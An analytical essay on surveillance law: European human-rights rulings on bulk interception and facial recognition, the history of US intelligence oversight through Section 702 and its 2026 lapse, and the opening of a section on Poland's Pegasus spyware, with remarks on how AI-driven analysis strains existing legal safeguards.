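The Grand Chamber held that whoever authorises surveillance must be able to check for reasonable suspicion against the person concerned. The two cases suggest that an overseer's access to information matters more than whether the overseer is a judge. A three-member commission that sees the minister's orders every month can restrain an agency better than a judge who sees only what the agency chooses to show.

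In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (January 2016), two members of a Hungarian civil-liberties group challenged a law that let the justice minister authorise an anti-terrorism police unit to search homes secretly, open mail and record communications. No court was involved, and the law could reach virtually anyone in Hungary. The judges gave "necessary" a stricter meaning, ruling that secret surveillance must be strictly necessary both in general, to safeguard democratic institutions, and in each individual operation, to obtain vital intelligence.

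The second requirement is more demanding, and a service that searches millions of messages to find out whether there is anyone to investigate would struggle to meet it.

### Bulk interception after 2021

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that American and British agencies were collecting communications in bulk. Sixteen organisations and individuals took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Human Rights, whose Grand Chamber ruled in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* on 25 May 2021. It decided a Swedish case, *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, on the same day.

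The majority held that the Convention does not forbid bulk interception, and gave three main reasons. First, hostile states and criminal networks can now communicate undetected, and a cyberattack can be discovered only in the digital domain. Second, intelligence services use bulk interception largely to watch people abroad, whom they often cannot monitor in other ways. Third, bulk interception is in principle preventive, so a requirement of reasonable suspicion suits it less well than it suits a criminal investigation. The majority therefore gave states wide discretion in deciding whether to adopt such a system, but much less in how they run it.

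#### The safeguards at each stage

The judges divided bulk interception into four stages and reasoned that the intrusion grows with each stage. They required "end-to-end safeguards", which start before any messages are collected and continue after they have been used.

At the first stage, the service copies traffic from chosen cables or other routes. Most of it belongs to people of no interest to the service. A body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation beforehand. That body must know the operation's purpose and the routes the service is likely to tap.

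Computers then search the copied traffic with selectors. A strong selector, such as an email address, picks out one person, while a complex query looks for a combination of features. The authorisation must name at least the categories of selectors. When a strong selector points to an identifiable person, the service must record why using it is necessary and proportionate, and someone within the service must check that justification objectively before the search.

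At the third stage, an analyst examines the search results. The judges considered protection most necessary here and required the law to set out procedures for selecting and examining the material.

Finally, the service stores the results, writes reports and may share them. It may send material abroad only if it collected that material in line with the Convention. The receiving state must store the material securely and limit its further disclosure, and an independent body must control the transfers.

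An independent authority has to supervise all four stages, using detailed records that the service must keep. Anyone who suspects that the service has intercepted their communications must also be able to complain to an independent body, even if the service has not notified them. That body must give reasons for its decisions and be able to order the service to stop unlawful interception and destroy the material.

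When the European Court of Human Rights reviews a bulk interception system, it asks whether national law clearly defines eight things:

1. the grounds on which the authorities may approve bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which they may intercept an individual's communications
3. the procedure for granting authorisation
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for passing it to others
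6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and when the service must destroy the material
7. how an independent authority supervises compliance, and what it can do about breaches
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and what powers it has

The same safeguards apply to communications data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where. The judges recognised that collecting such data in bulk can reveal a person's social network, movements and habits even if every message is encrypted.

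#### How the two countries fared

The court ruled unanimously against the British system. A government minister issued the warrants, and the applications did not name the categories of selectors. Analysts could use a strong selector without prior approval, after choosing a justification from a drop-down menu and adding some text of their own. The minister's certificates were supposed to limit what analysts could read, but they used descriptions as general as intelligence on terrorism. The system also violated freedom of expression because it did not protect journalists' confidential material well enough.

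Sweden came closer to meeting the Court's requirements. Its signals intelligence agency, the FRA, needed a special court's permission to intercept communications, and a chamber of the Court had approved the system in 2018. The Grand Chamber nevertheless found three shortcomings. Sweden had no clear rule on destroying material that contained no personal data, and the FRA did not have to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence to foreign partners. Review after the fact was also inadequate, because the inspectorate responsible for it had conflicting roles and complainants received no reasons for decisions.

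These are fairly demanding corrections to a system with real controls. None of them would reduce the amount that Sweden collects.

### Whether procedure replaced limits

Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak agreed that Britain had violated Article 8 but thought the new test too weak. In a joint opinion they pointed out that the eight criteria list the subjects a state's law must cover but specify little of what it must forbid. The court also weighs the system as a whole, so a strong safeguard can make up for a weak one. The three judges wanted fixed minimum safeguards. They would have let a service examine an identified person's messages only if it could show to an independent body, preferably a judge, that the person might be involved in a threat to national security or in contact with someone who was.

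Judge Pinto de Albuquerque went further and wrote that the court had opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother". He found it circular for the government to say that bulk interception could not require suspicion because it was untargeted, and that it was untargeted because it did not require suspicion. He also disputed that bulk interception was aimed mainly at foreigners. The British government had told the court that analysts ran many thousands of searches of communications data a week on people known or believed to be in the UK. By his count, 23 European states prohibited untargeted bulk interception and only seven practised it.

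The three judges had the stronger argument. The majority's reasons justify some searching without a suspect, since a service cannot name a spy it has not yet found. But they do not explain why suspicion should stay irrelevant once an analyst types in a particular person's email address. The service then has a target, and approval by a colleague is weak protection for that person.

Critics outside the court were also disappointed. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) notes that the judges no longer treated access to the data as a separate interference with privacy. Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) says the two rulings are more accurately described as a "grand normalization of mass surveillance" than as a win for privacy.

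Five judges dissented on intelligence from abroad because the majority did not require independent authorisation before Britain asked a foreign service for intercepted material. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque gave the example of a message between two Londoners that travels through an American server. Britain needs independent authorisation to intercept the message, but not to receive a copy from the Americans if they intercept it at the other end of the cable.

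AI challenges the four-stage model, which treats the automated search as a sorting step and the analyst's reading as the serious intrusion. A language model can read every message during the search, summarise it and estimate its author's political views before any analyst is involved. The judges said that automatic processing increases the need for safeguards and that protection must be strongest when information about a particular person is analysed. A future court could apply this reasoning to analysis by a machine. It would also have to decide whether an instruction such as "find people hostile to the government" is an acceptable category of selector, which the eight criteria do not settle.

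### Facial recognition and encryption

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist. Police found pictures of his protest on a public Telegram channel. According to the Human Rights Guide's *Glukhin v. Russia*, he said that the police used facial recognition to identify him from screenshots, then used live facial recognition a few days later to find and arrest him. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration.

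He could not prove how the police had found him. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, explains in *European Court of Human Rights* that the judges accepted his account because nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly, and because the government did not deny using the technology. The ruling extends the logic of *Klass*, in which a state also could not win by keeping its methods secret.

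In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It held that using facial recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could deter others from protesting. It said that states using the technology need detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, and even stronger safeguards for live recognition. The court found no pressing social need for the police to use facial recognition in this case.

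Cocito (2024) observes that in *Glukhin v. Russia* the court called facial recognition highly intrusive without finding it inconsistent with fundamental rights. The facts also made the case easy. Glukhin had endangered nobody by carrying a cardboard figure, so the judges did not have to decide whether a democracy could use the technology to search a crowd for a suspected foreign agent.

An English court has since shown how a state can satisfy the requirement for rules. On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on using live facial recognition in London, which compares passers-by with police watchlists, as New Law Journal reports. The judges held that the policy had a sufficient basis in law. The claimants were a man whom police had stopped and the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, according to *Anya Proops KC and Raphael Hogarth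 for successful Met Commissioner*, published by 11KBW, the chambers of the police's barristers. The ruling is compatible with *Glukhin*, but it supports the worry that well-drafted rules can make very widespread scanning lawful.

Other bodies have been stricter about necessity. The EU's Court of Justice, which is separate from the Strasbourg court, ruled on 19 March 2026 that police may not automatically take fingerprints and photographs and must show a specific need (Mazzantini, 2026). The case began with an arrest at a protest in France, where police photographs go into a database used for facial recognition, according to La Quadrature du Net's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling*. Austria's data protection authority found that police had acted unlawfully when they compared a protest photograph with more than 600,000 faces. The search had led to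 an investigation of an innocent person, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* by epicenter.works, which brought the complaint.

The court came closest to setting a fixed limit on surveillance in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russia's security service had ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it could not do this for end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening the encryption for everyone. The judges agreed that the demand would affect all users, including those who posed no threat, and found it disproportionate. They also objected to a law that made internet companies store everyone's messages and give the security services direct access.

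This reasoning is more protective than the 2021 reasoning, because better supervision would not have repaired a weakened encryption system. It also limits AI surveillance in practice, whoever is in government, because a model cannot analyse the content of messages that the state cannot read. The model can still analyse the communications data.

### The AI convention's exception for national security

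The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights and do not undermine democratic institutions.

A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic processes. The treaty excludes national defence entirely but covers ordinary police work.

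European states that use the exemption are still bound by Article 8 and the rulings above. The United States has never been bound by the European Convention, so the limits on its exempt activities depend more on its own law and its other treaties. The treaty containing the exemption also creates no court. It demands least of exempt activities, which would include the use of most of the tools that Amodei wants democracies to use against autocracies.

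### Which states changed their law

Russia mostly went in the opposite direction. Days after the *Zakharov* judgment in December 2015, it passed a law allowing its Constitutional Court to declare Strasbourg rulings unenforceable. The next year it adopted the storage rules at issue in *Podchasov*. Russia left the Convention in September 2022. The Strasbourg court could still decide *Glukhin*, as Digital Watch's *ECtHR ruled that intrusive facial recognition technology violates freedom of expression* notes, but by then Russian law barred carrying out new judgments.

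Hungary remained a party to the Convention and kept the system that the court had condemned. In 2022 the court found another violation under the same legislation, in *Hüttl v. Hungary*. In 2021, journalists had revealed that someone had targeted Hungarian reporters and lawyers with Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone. In 2024 the court ruled in *Pietrzak* against Poland, whose government had also been accused of misusing surveillance powers.

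Bulgaria is a more ambiguous case. It lost in 2007, amended its law and set up a supervisory body, then lost again in 2022 because the controls still did not work well enough in practice.

The United Kingdom changed its surveillance law the most. Voorhoof (2021), in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, points out that the country had already replaced the condemned law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 by the time of the judgment. Under that act, a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's warrant. The Strasbourg case was only part of the reason for the change, since Snowden's disclosures and critical reports at home had already created pressure for reform. After the ruling, the government also strengthened protections for journalists' material.

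Parliament then loosened a different set of controls with a 2024 act that made it easier for the intelligence services to keep large personal datasets if the people in them have little or no expectation of privacy. The government argued, among other things, that the old rules made it too hard to use such data to train machine-learning models.

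## US intelligence surveillance from COINTELPRO to Section 702

The Strasbourg court has no power over American surveillance, so the limits on it come from the US Constitution, Congress and the agencies' overseers. Since the 1950s those limits have followed a rough cycle. The government expanded surveillance to meet a foreign threat, and officials turned it on Americans who had little to do with that threat. Someone exposed what the officials had done, and Congress passed reforms. Then a new threat led to another expansion, usually with a firmer legal basis than the last.

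### COINTELPRO

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) started COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program, in August 1956. Its first target was the Communist Party USA. The party took money and direction from Moscow, and some of its members had spied for the Soviet Union in the 1930s and 1940s. The threat was therefore partly real, although the party was already small and losing members. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, wanted to disrupt the party as well as watch it. Agents sent anonymous letters to wreck marriages and careers, spread rumours that loyal members were informers, and provoked quarrels between groups.

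By 1968 the FBI had extended these methods to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black organisations and the student left. Headquarters approved more than 2,300 actions over fifteen years, and few of the later targets had any meaningful tie to a foreign power.

The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King shows how the foreign threat was used to justify domestic surveillance. One of King's advisers, Stanley Levison, had once been close to the Communist Party, and in October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the chief law officer of an elected government, approved wiretaps on King. Agents also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms. They found no evidence that he was a Communist, but they recorded evidence of extramarital affairs. In November 1964, a few weeks before he received the Nobel Peace Prize, the FBI sent him a tape and an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion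 to kill himself. The campaign began before the formal programme against Black organisations but used the same methods.

On 8 March 1971 eight activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and stole its files. They mailed copies to journalists and to two members of Congress, who gave theirs to the FBI. The *Washington Post* published the story although the attorney general asked it not to. One page contained the word COINTELPRO without explanation. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended the COINTELPRO programmes the next month. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for more of the files and began to receive them in December 1973.

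### The *Keith* decision and the Church Committee

Meanwhile, the Supreme Court settled part of the law in June 1972, when it ruled that the president could not order wiretaps without a warrant to protect the country from domestic subversion. The case involved three members of the White Panthers, a radical group, who were charged with conspiring to bomb government property. One of them was also charged with bombing a CIA office in Michigan, and the government had overheard him on a wiretap without a warrant. Judge Damon Keith had ruled against the government, and all eight justices who heard the case upheld his decision.

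Justice Lewis Powell wrote that "domestic security" is vague and that a government can easily come to see its political critics as a threat. Officials therefore had to persuade a judge before they tapped a phone. The justices expressly left open what the president may do about foreign powers and their agents. That exception made sense, but it gave officials a strong reason to describe surveillance as foreign, and most later disputes have been about what counts as foreign.

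In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement in the United States. The Senate responded by creating a select committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. Its staff traced individual programmes through the agencies' files and then questioned the officials who ran them. They interviewed some 800 people, reviewed about 110,000 documents and published most of what they found.

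The committee reported that the CIA had opened almost a quarter of a million letters and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams. FBI headquarters alone held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. Presidents of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon, had received political information from the FBI. Church warned in 1975 that if a dictator ever took charge in Washington, the NSA's technology would leave Americans "no place to hide".

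### The 1978 act and its special court

Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and in 1978 passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government now had to show a special court that there was probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or its agent. It could not treat an American as an agent solely because of speech or protest protected by the First Amendment.

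The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret and normally hears only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 it approved more than 33,900 applications and rejected eleven, which made it look like a rubber stamp. But Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, said in 2013 that the judges had required substantial changes to about a quarter of the applications in one three-month period.

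These individual orders are still rare. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) reports that 606 people and groups were under them in 2025, including 49 US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents, and American companies and associations. The FBI could not have met the standard for such an order against most COINTELPRO targets. The 1978 act worked well on its own terms for more than twenty years, until a president decided to bypass it.

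### The warrantless programme after September 2001

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) traces the present system to a classified order that President George W. Bush issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under that order, the NSA intercepted international calls and emails of people inside the United States without seeking approval from the special court. It also collected telephone and internet records in bulk. The administration told only a few members of Congress about this and swore them to secrecy.

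The first real resistance came from inside the government. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify part of the programme as lawful. Bush changed the programme after senior officials prepared to resign. The public learned of the interceptions only in December 2005, when the *New York Times* published a story it had held for more than a year at the government's request.

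Congress had responded to the exposure of COINTELPRO with many prohibitions, but this time it mostly made the practice legal. It passed a temporary law in 2007 and replaced it in 2008 with Section 702 of FISA, which lets the government target foreigners abroad without a court order for each one. The 2008 act also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over the earlier interceptions. But it added a ban on targeting a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages, and it requires the government to get a court order to target an American abroad.

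Lawyers and human rights groups challenged Section 702 at once, but in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court dismissed their case five to four because they could not prove that anyone had intercepted their communications. The European Court of Human Rights had declined to require such proof in *Klass v. Germany* thirty-five years earlier.

### Snowden and the USA FREEDOM Act

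In June 2013, four months after that ruling, the press began publishing documents from Edward Snowden. The first was an order from the special court requiring Verizon to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. The law allowed the government to obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the judges had secretly accepted that everyone's records were relevant. Other documents described how the NSA used Section 702 to obtain messages from companies such as Google and Microsoft.

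In 2014 the Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, found no case in which the call records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection of call records under the Patriot Act. From then on, telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those connected with a specific search term. The act also let the special court appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy, and required the government to publish the court's important rulings or summaries of them.

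The replacement programme lasted four years. The NSA found that it had received records it was not entitled to, deleted several years' worth in 2018 and then stopped collecting. The legal authority expired in March 2020, and Congress did not revive it. Even a powerful agency can therefore lose a surveillance power, which counts against the strong form of the ratchet effect. But the programme had produced very little intelligence, so the NSA lost little by ending it. Section 702, which the agency valued far more, survived the Snowden affair almost unchanged.

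### How Section 702 works

Section 702 collects through these steps:

1. Once a year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence tell the special court which kinds of foreign intelligence they want. There are now four: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The court reviews the categories and the agencies' rules, and can approve them for up to a year.
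2. An analyst chooses a target, who must be a foreigner reasonably believed to be abroad and likely to have information of one of these kinds. No judge approves the individual choice.
3. The analyst enters the target's email address or telephone number, and an American provider has to hand over the messages.
4. The NSA and the FBI collect the messages. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center can see some of them in raw form. The FBI can see material only from targets relevant to its full national security investigations, about 3 per cent of them in 2025.
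5. Staff search the stored messages by name, number or address. They may search for an American if they have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence. At the FBI they must write down the reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer first, but they do not need a warrant.

Americans' messages enter the databases at the third step, because a target's correspondence includes whatever Americans wrote to the target. The agencies call this incidental collection, and they have never published an estimate of how many Americans it affects.

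The Oversight Board and the intelligence agencies say that Section 702 is not bulk collection because the agencies choose each target individually. That fairly distinguishes it from the Swedish and British systems challenged at the European Court of Human Rights. But the number of targets grew from 89,138 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025, when it was more than 570 times the number of targets under individual court orders. The FISA court approves the targeting rules annually, but nobody outside the executive reviews any of these targets before collection begins.

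### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI matters most here because it can open a criminal case against the person it finds. In the first half of 2021, it ran about 3.17 million searches of Section 702 data on US persons, nearly all of them in batches in which one user checked possible victims of a Russian cyberattack. Until that summer, the FBI's system included Section 702 data in searches unless staff opted out. The FBI then made staff opt in and required lawyers to approve large batches. Searches fell to about 223,000 in the second half of the year.

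Since then the government has counted each search term once, however often staff use it:

| Twelve months to November | FBI search terms about US persons | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The intelligence office calls the latest change in FBI queries of Americans' data a slight increase. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), which draws on an FBI letter to Congress, gave the change more prominence. The figures can overstate the number of Americans involved, because one person may have ten search terms, and a batch that includes a single American is counted as entirely American.

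#### Documented misuse

Between 2020 and early 2022 the FBI made more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The subjects included Black Lives Matter protesters, people suspected of taking part in the Capitol attack of January 2021, journalists, crime victims and members of Congress. In one batch an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers thought only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to justify a search.

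Nothing in the public record suggests that the FBI used these searches to harass people as it had harassed King. Many seem to have been the work of careless officials. That makes the misuse less sinister, but it is just as relevant to AI because the main cause was a system that let officials search with almost no effort.

#### Whether the new rules worked

In April 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 for two years through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act wrote the FBI's recent changes into law, required approval before every search for an American, and required the Justice Department to audit each search afterwards. It also banned most searches made solely to find evidence of ordinary crime.

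Official assessments of the result are favourable. Staff at the Oversight Board reported that 98.66 per cent of the FBI's searches on US persons followed the rules in the first year. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) concluded that the widespread improper searching appeared to have stopped.

Both findings cover only what the FBI counted as a search. Its staff had also used a tool to filter messages already on screen for those of a particular person. They did not record this as a search, so nobody audited it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants tighter limits, argues that the improvement "cannot be taken at face value". It adds that, according to press reports, the special court found in March 2026 that the FBI had kept using a similar tool and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too.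 The Daily Caller News Foundation (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that the court had forbidden them.

The Oversight Board's staff answer that the FBI's earlier filter probably did little harm, because it mostly showed messages that the first search had already found. But part of the objection is that the filter let officials look at a particular American without explaining why, which the rules are meant to make them do. The fall from 119,383 is probably too large for filters alone to explain, and the opt-in rule convincingly explains part of it, but the exact figures for 2024 and 2025 are unreliable.

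"Sensitive" searches, which concern politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Some may have been made to warn people whom foreign hackers had targeted. But misuse of the COINTELPRO kind would also fall into this category, and the public cannot distinguish the two from the total alone.

### The evidence that the programme is useful

The government has a much better case for Section 702 than it had for the call records. According to the Oversight Board's staff, NSA information from Section 702 appeared in 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's main intelligence summary, in 2025. The CIA's director attributed 70 per cent of the agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons to Section 702. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, credits it with 77 per cent of the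 FBI's technical reporting on Russia and 53 per cent on China.

The staff also say Section 702 helped foreign police arrest people planning to attack a concert in Europe. They say it revealed that Iranian hackers were researching a former senior US official, and that Chinese hackers were trying to get into an American transport hub.

The agencies supplied these examples, and outsiders cannot check them. The percentages show how much analysts use the programme, not what they would have missed without it. Even so, the amount and variety of evidence make it hard to believe the programme does little. Much of its work is defence against authoritarian states, so this case supports Amodei's argument.

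The evidence for searching Section 702 data for Americans without a warrant is weaker. The best public example is from 2023, when the FBI identified a man in the United States who had been researching infrastructure sites to attack, searched for him in the data and disrupted the plot within a month. The case shows that such searches can be valuable, but not that a judge would have refused a warrant or taken too long to grant one.

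#### The dispute over warrants

*Section 702*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it lawfully holds, and notes that the special court has accepted this view four times. It compares the databases to tax returns, which the FBI can obtain in a tax fraud case. But the comparison supports the case for requiring a warrant at least as much, because since 1976 federal investigators have generally needed a judge's order to obtain tax returns when investigating crimes unrelated to tax. Congress imposed that requirement because it had seen what the Nixon administration wanted to do with tax files.

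One trial judge has sided with the critics. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man, pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorism and learned only later that the government had used Section 702 against him. In December 2024, the judge ruled that some of the searches for his messages had required a warrant, but let the evidence stand. *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) covers the case. In April 2024, an amendment that would have required a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote, 212 to 212.

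A warrant rule with exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent, such as victims of hacking, would probably be only a small burden. If it applied to the contents of messages, it would cover at most about 15,000 recorded search terms a year at the 2025 level. The FBI used roughly half of those terms, and the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used the rest. The rule would not protect foreigners, whose messages analysts could still search freely.

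### How the overseers performed

The special court has been better at correcting procedures than at limiting the programme. In 2011 it found that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year and had misdescribed this to the judges. In February 2025 it refused to approve the new drugs category until the NSA and CIA tightened their rules on Americans. Yet it approved Section 702 again after finding "persistent and widespread" violations by the FBI. The court also depends on the government to report its own mistakes. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes how disagreements between the FBI and the Justice Department about what the rules meant delayed reports to the court.

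The congressional intelligence committees have often known about problems without being able to tell the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, publicly asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew the answer was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so, and the public found out from Snowden three months later. The Church Committee had similar access to secrets and did far more with it because it was determined to publish.

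Inspectors general, who audit agencies from the inside, have produced some of the most careful evidence. In 2009, five of them reported that officials had difficulty naming specific successes of Bush's surveillance programme. But the 2025 review of the FBI relied on reports by the FBI and the Justice Department, so it could easily have missed problems with activity they did not count as searches. Inspectors general also have little protection from dismissal, as President Trump showed when he removed about seventeen of them in January 2025.

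That month Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Oversight Board. Only Beth Williams remained, and the board cannot vote with one member. Two of the three sued, and a judge ordered their return in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the order. The removals have affected the board's reports. In 2023 the board recommended, by three votes to two, that the FBI and other agencies need the special court's approval to see the results of searches for Americans. Williams voted against this. The April 2026 report, which lists only Williams and was not approved by a quorum, says that the programme makes the country safer, that its safeguards are robust and that fear of discipline may be stopping FBI staff from running searches they should run.

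The staff report is detailed and useful, and the worry about missed searches is reasonable. It also repeats the board's unanimous 2014 view that Section 702 would be a "relatively poor vehicle" for repressing dissent, because it cannot collect all of any American's messages. That argument holds for a government that wants a full picture of one opponent, but it is weaker for one that wants to know which journalists and activists talk to foreigners, because it could look for those contacts in the communications of hundreds of thousands of targets.

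Leaks did more than any of these bodies to start reform. The Media burglary, the press reports of 1974 and 2005, and Snowden's disclosures each revealed something that judges or politicians had approved or failed to stop. But leaks are a poor safeguard. Leakers break the law, may reveal legitimate operations along with improper ones, and usually act years after the abuse begins. Leaks also depend on someone objecting, which is less likely when a system is automated and fewer people operate it.

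### The lapse of June 2026

The sunset clause in Section 702 has been more dependable. Congress has had to renew the law every few years, and the renewals of 2018 and 2024 both added limits but also expanded the law. The 2024 act extended it to drug trafficking and widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told Congress that the government could now compel a "dizzying range" of companies, while the Oversight Board's staff say the government has used the new definition sparingly.

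The two-year renewal was due to end on 20 April 2026. On 17 March the special court approved another year of surveillance, in the still-secret opinion that reportedly dealt with the filtering tools. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the opinion before the debate, but it did not. In June Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the opinion described "serious abuses". He could give the details only in a classified letter that senators had to read in a secure room.

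In April the House rejected renewals of five years and 18 months (Michigan Public, 2026), and Congress extended Section 702 for ten days. The Senate then declined to take up a three-year renewal the House had passed (The Washington Times, 2026), and a second extension ran to 12 June. Shortly before that date, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, as temporary head of the intelligence office, and Democratic support collapsed. On 11 June the House voted down a further extension, by 218 to 198 according to Proton. The law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted.

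Collection did not stop. According to *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a Congressional Research Service analysis for members of Congress, existing court approvals remain valid until they expire, and companies must still obey them. The current approval runs to 17 March 2027. This sensibly avoids a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also makes a deadline much less pressing.

In November the heads of the intelligence office, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but negotiators had not agreed to this as of 18 November. More than 25 civil-liberties groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports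 that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to act before the new Congress took over. Wyden, who wanted a warrant rule first, said that real reform had never felt so close.

Pulte's appointment made Congress confront a real example of who can inherit a surveillance power. Democrats who had been ready to renew the law turned against renewal when they saw who would be in charge of it, though some supported it again within months. Because a renewal lasts longer than an appointment, the rules have to be good enough for an official like Pulte no matter who is in charge when Congress votes.

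If Congress does nothing by March 2027, the government will generally need a court order for each target, as it did under the 1978 act. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. Depending on its terms, such an order could bring back surveillance on the president's authority alone, which is how the programme began in 2001.

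### AI and the definition of a search

The 2024 act set no separate rules for analysing the collected messages with AI. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework that barred agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, but a president can withdraw such a framework without Congress's approval.

The protections for Americans therefore depend heavily on what counts as a search. The agencies' rules define one as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" messages or data about them, and the extra protections apply when a term is likely to identify a particular US person. An analyst might ask a language model to read a foreign target's correspondence and list everyone in it who seems hostile to the administration. The list may consist entirely of Americans, even though the analyst typed no American's name. The analyst would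 need a foreign intelligence purpose to retrieve the correspondence, but it is unclear whether having the model analyze it would require written reasons, approval or an audit.

The dispute about filtering tools is an early version of this problem, because it also concerns what officials may do with messages they have already retrieved. If the press reports are right, the special court has already decided that narrowing the results to one person requires the same safeguards as searching for that person. The same reasoning should apply when a model picks out the person unprompted, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it does while the opinion stays secret. The rules also don't cover personal data that agencies buy from commercial brokers, which they can analyse without going to the court.

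## Poland's use of Pegasus spyware against the opposition

Most of the FBI's improper searches look careless, but in Poland someone used government-grade spyware on the head of the opposition's election campaign. The national-conservative Law and Justice party (PiS) governed the country from 2015 to 2023. In 2017 its government bought Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

### What Pegasus does and why Poland bought it

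Pegasus lets an operator take control of a smartphone remotely, either by sending a link that infects the phone when its owner opens it or by exploiting an app flaw that requires no action from the owner. *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026) explains that the operator can then read messages, files and contacts, and switch on the microphone and camera. Encryption does not prevent this, because the spyware reads messages on the phone itself. Unlike the order to Telegram in *Podchasov*, Pegasus affects one phone at a time, but it collects far more from that phone, including messages written years before the surveillance began.

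Jarosław Kaczyński, the PiS leader, confirmed the purchase in January 2022 and argued that older systems could not read the encrypted messages that criminals now used. The party still says Poland needed Pegasus to fight crime and protect national security. It adds that the services used it only with court approval and against legitimate suspects, according to Notes from Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026).

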